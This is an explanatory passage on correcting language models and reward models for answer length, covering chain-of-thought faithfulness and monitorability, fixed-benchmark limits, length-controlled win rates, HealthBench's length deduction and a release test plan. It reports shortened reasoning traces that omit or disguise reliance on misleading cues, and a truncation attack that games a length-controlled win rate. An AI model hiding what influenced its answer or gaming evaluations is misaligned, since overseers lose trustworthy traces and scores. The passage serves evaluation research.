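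One test asked whether a patient had diabetes. The original Olmo model always answered yes when the patient's glucose was in the diabetic range, and answered no for 99% of the other patients. With L1 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose as reliably.

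Inconsistent answers are a problem even if nobody reads the traces, because two identical patients could get different diagnoses. The effect varied between tasks, and some models became more consistent at predicting bank customers' decisions or whether breast cancer would return. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured these changes against the original models, so some of them may come from the math training rather than the shortening.

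They also tested monitorability, which is whether another model can tell from the trace alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. This remained easy when the prompt revealed the user's preferences. The monitoring score, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The trained models were also no more sycophantic than the originals.

Misleading cues added to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, were harder to detect. Most of the trained models lost little monitorability, usually 0.1 or less. But with L1's smallest budget, 512 tokens, the monitorability score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

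Some of these very short traces left out the cue. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming its own medical argument in 37% of responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would count these traces as faithful, while a judge looking for reliance on the cue might not.

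The results at the smallest budget also depend on the prompt. L1 trains a model to follow many length targets, and the researchers tested it with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Differences between those budgets therefore show how the requested length affects a model trained to obey it. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 3,000-token budget kept traces close to their original length and caused little loss of monitorability.

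These results don't show that shorter traces are generally more or less faithful. The medical test, which is the closest to the MMLU hint test, found mostly small losses, whereas the two-week project reported gains for Qwen3-4B. But L1 penalises deviations from the target length in both right and wrong responses, while Arora and Zanette's penalty applies only to correct ones. A direct comparison would require training the same model separately with each kind of penalty and scoring the traces with the same definition of faithfulness.

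## Testing whether a shorter model is still as helpful

A developer who has trained a model to write less must decide whether to release it. The best comparison is a second model with the same starting point and the same training except for the length correction. Comparing the shorter model only with the starting model mixes the effect of the correction with everything else that training changed. The developer should accept the shorter model only if:

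- its answers contain less text that a reader could do without
- they still contain the facts, reasons and warnings that readers need, on complex requests as well as simple ones
- no other fault, such as overconfidence or flattery, has grown
- people who don't know which model wrote which answer find the new answers at least as useful

Researchers often rely on weaker evidence, such as the corrected reward model's score on a fixed benchmark or a win rate adjusted for length. Both can look good while the answers get worse. The results below are for visible answers, except on GSM8K, where the response is a worked solution.

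### Why a fixed benchmark is not enough

A benchmark such as RewardBench2 tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy generates new ones, which can differ systematically from those in the benchmark.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that a correction for length can pass its own test automatically. A typical correction estimates how strongly scores depend on length in a fixed set of responses, then subtracts the estimated effect. Checking the result on the same set will always show zero dependence, even if scores still depend on length in the trained policy's answers.

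Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. If a correction doubles every gap between scores, the rankings and the benchmark result stay the same. But the trained policy's probabilities depend exponentially on those gaps, so training would favour the higher-scoring answers much more strongly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a correction. They also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

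### The possible outcomes and two theorems

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the uncorrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature did. An irrelevant feature is one that doesn't itself make an answer better, such as sounding confident.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
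|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify their own GRPO experiment, in which a length penalty lowered factual accuracy and raised stated confidence, as harmful substitution.

Their impossibility theorem covers every score that depends only on a fixed set of responses, including ranking accuracy and the correlation between reward and length, even if the benchmark includes each response's true quality. They prove that the same reward model and correction can produce identical benchmark results with four different starting models, while training leads to a different outcome for each: success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection.

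For example, in the simplified case with normal distributions, suppose the credit per unit of length and β are both 0.1. Removing that credit then changes another feature's average by −ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
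|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Each row describes a different starting model. The benchmark contains none of their answers, so its results are the same in every row.

The companion theorem shows that a developer who also has answers from the policies trained with and without the correction can always tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other features in those answers. Both theorems assume that training reaches the best possible balance between reward and KL penalty. The companion theorem also requires a measure of true quality and a list of the irrelevant features, none of which may duplicate another.

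The companion theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because the developer measures the same two things that define the outcomes. In practice, developers can use it to decide what to measure. They can't observe true quality directly, so they have to rely on indirect measures such as fact checks and human judgements. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even a good result only rules out substitution among the listed features.

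Fixed benchmarks are still useful despite the impossibility theorem. A bad result is still a warning, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a good result is misleading. Its proof also applies only to benchmarks whose responses don't come from the starting model, as is usual. A developer can get some of the information these benchmarks miss with little compute by sampling many answers from the starting model, letting the corrected reward model pick the best, and examining the answers it picks. The checks Lamparth and colleagues recommend include this best-of-N test and a short training run.

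If a paper presents a correction as a general method, one recommendation is to test it on at least two unrelated starting models and track length, confidence and sycophancy. A developer who wants to release one model needs to test only the starting model it came from.

### How published corrections did under these tests

Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N selection to re-test two corrections on five reward models. The corrections were Huang and colleagues' calibration and the length-direction removal method from *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote.

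On AlpacaEval, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length (from 0.316 to 0.037), but not the correlation within prompts. Within prompts, the four recent reward models had negative correlations after calibration, and three of these were stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five reward models had positive correlations after calibration, and those of the four recent models were larger than before.

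Correcting a reward model for length can create a bias within prompts. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 50 and 150 tokens and both score 1, while two essays on another topic have 400 and 600 tokens and both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.43 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line lowers the longer essay's score by about 0.86 relative to the shorter one, so the corrected reward model penalises length in essays.

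These changes affected which answers the reward models picked. The length-controlled win rate fell below its uncorrected level in two cases and rose above it in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. In two cases the loss exceeded the researchers' margin for noise. Removing the length direction improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and found that none reported enough to certify success:

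- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, including the two corrections in the re-test.
- Twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected policy, but not whether other irrelevant features had changed.
- The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy sounded. The 12 with better answers may well have succeeded, but their published evidence is also compatible with contaminated success and, in some cases, with harmful substitution that the quality measure missed.

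### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers often compare chat models by asking a language model to judge their answers against those of a baseline model. The judge's preference for long answers distorts the resulting win rate. To correct this in AlpacaEval, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

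The model term is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further text hardly changes the prediction.

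After fitting the regression, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the model's predicted chance of winning over all 805 instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if each of its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate against its standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although that improvement was not quite statistically significant.

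However, the adjustment can hide a loss of useful content. Suppose a developer compares a shortened model with the original on 100 prompts. On 50 of them, the answers are equally long and the new model wins half the time. On the other 50, the new model leaves out steps the reader needs and wins only 20% of the time. Its ordinary win rate is 35%. The regression can fit these results perfectly with a model term of zero by attributing all the extra losses to length. Setting the length term to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%, the same as if the new model had left out nothing useful.

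Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this problem by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on φ, the regression's length term, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model's quality before length. This reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. A simpler adjustment, which calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and averages them, rose by 40.8 points under the same attack.

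The estimate is also unreliable if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because the data then contain almost no answers of equal length from which to estimate how the model would do. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out this problem and suggests that it may explain a surprisingly high score for one of its own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. A model whose answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's would have the same problem.

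Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, a method they call AdapAlpaca. This can also hide lost content, because a short answer that has lost its warning is compared with another short answer, which may also be too short to include the warning.

A developer should report both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rate. If the ordinary rate falls while the length-controlled rate holds steady, either the judge favors longer answers or the new answers leave out something useful. The developer has to read the answers to tell which.

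### HealthBench Professional's length adjustment

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI published in 2026, checks the content of a response and deducts points for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, describes it as 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. Physicians wrote each case its own rubric. A grading model awards points for the items in the rubric, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

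The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which presents a medical model, gives the adjustment as

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

A 4,000-character answer therefore loses about 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. As written, the formula also raises the score of answers under 2,000 characters, so a 1,000-character answer gains about 0.029. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, cite an appendix of OpenAI's paper for the same rate but describe only a deduction for characters beyond 2,000.

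The deduction for length is small compared with the value of an important rubric item. A 150-character warning lowers the score by 0.0044, but if it is worth 3 of the rubric's 30 points, it also adds 0.1. A useful warning that the rubric's author didn't think of gets the same deduction and no points.

A larger deduction can reverse a ranking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a rate of 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a related benchmark. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B scored higher before the deduction but 16 points lower after it (25.25 against 41.21 out of 100).

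Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which built MDIA, a medical system made of several agents running on Google's Gemini models. They found that MDIA's answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. They attribute the low scores to missing clinical details, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because short and long answers came from different cases and some of the short ones may have been failed responses.

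Cruz and Rey-Blanco then capped answers at 3,000 characters and told the system to cut filler but keep details such as doses and warning signs. Mean length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627, and the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. They conclude that the cap preserved the clinical content.

Their own figures suggest otherwise. They estimate that shorter answers reduced the deduction by 0.047, yet the adjusted score rose by only 0.011, so the score before the deduction must have fallen by about 0.036. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the reported score also fell, from 0.677 to 0.659. (One footnote reverses those two figures, but the tables and the discussion both show a fall.) Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the loss is uncertain, but a developer who saw only the adjusted GPT-5.4 score would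 have no reason to look for it.

In an earlier change to the same system, the developers added a two-section template for requests that gave little information. This seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases, but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. Scores rose by 22.3 points in surgery and fell by 22.0 in rheumatology, though neither figure is precise because there were only 17 surgery cases and 8 rheumatology cases. The system had also applied the template to requests for advice, where it didn't fit, a problem that can't be seen from a single average.

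### A test plan

The following plan for visible answers combines these lessons. Developers should set the prompts, required items and acceptance limits before anyone sees the results.

1. **Screen the reward.** Sample many answers from the starting model and let the corrected reward model pick the best. If the chosen answers already lack warnings or sound too certain, change the reward before spending money on training.

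2. **Train the comparison model.** Train one model with the length correction and another without it, from the same start. Repeat both with several random seeds if the budget allows, since results can vary between runs.

3. **Separate the prompts by need.** One group should need short answers, such as a unit conversion or a single command. Another should need long ones, such as a treatment decision with several risks. Some questions should appear twice, with a beginner asking in one version and an expert in the other. Report every result by group.

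4. **Check required content.** For each prompt, people who know the subject list the facts, reasons and warnings that this reader needs. For a beginner's Git question, the list would include the command and the warning about `--hard`. A language model can look for the items, but people should check a sample of its verdicts. They should also read some of the text that the shorter model no longer writes, to see whether it was padding.

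5. **Track other faults.** Ask factual questions without answer options and record both accuracy and stated confidence. Then challenge correct answers to see whether the model abandons them, and include personal conflicts in which the user was at fault.

6. **Compare answers blind.** Show people both answers in random order without naming the models. Where possible, the judges should need the answer themselves, and the developer should test whether they can complete the task with it, since people can value a long answer that they only skim. Judges can see which answer is shorter, so some pairs should be ones in which the new model wrote the longer answer.

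The developer must also decide how large a loss is acceptable. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a small test can miss a real loss. Suppose the limit is a 3-point fall in required content. If the measured fall is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2-point rise to a 4-point fall, the developer can't yet accept the model, because the interval includes falls larger than 3 points. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 700 independent checks per model, although using the same prompts for both models can reduce that number.

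Reasoning traces need a simpler test, because their text only has to help the model reach a correct answer. The developer can compare the two models' accuracy at each level of difficulty, with several attempts per problem and a token limit high enough to avoid cutting off the longer model's traces. If people or programs monitor the traces, the developer should also test whether misleading influences are still visible in them.

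In this invented example, a developer tests two models on 800 simple and 200 complex prompts, and expert judges score the quality of each answer from 0 to 100.

| | Simple prompts | Complex prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words, without correction | 150 | 600 | 240 |
| Mean words, with correction | 90 | 350 | 142 |
| Quality, without correction | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Quality, with correction | 83 | 58 | 78 |
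| Required items present, without correction | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Required items present, with correction | 96% | 65% | 90% |
| Blind comparisons won by the shorter model | 58% | 35% | 53% |

The shorter model's answers are about 40% shorter, their average quality is unchanged, and people prefer them in a small majority of comparisons. A developer who looked only at those figures would release the model, even though its answers to complex questions are 12 points worse and leave out 35% of the required items, compared with 10% before. The average doesn't reflect this drop because simple prompts outnumber complex ones by four to one.

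The loss might not show up in Lamparth and colleagues' classification either, because it also relies on averages. If confidence and sycophancy hadn't changed, the correction would be classified as having no effect. The developer should reject this model, reduce the length pressure on complex prompts, and repeat the whole comparison with new prompts, since tuning against the old ones would make them a less reliable test.
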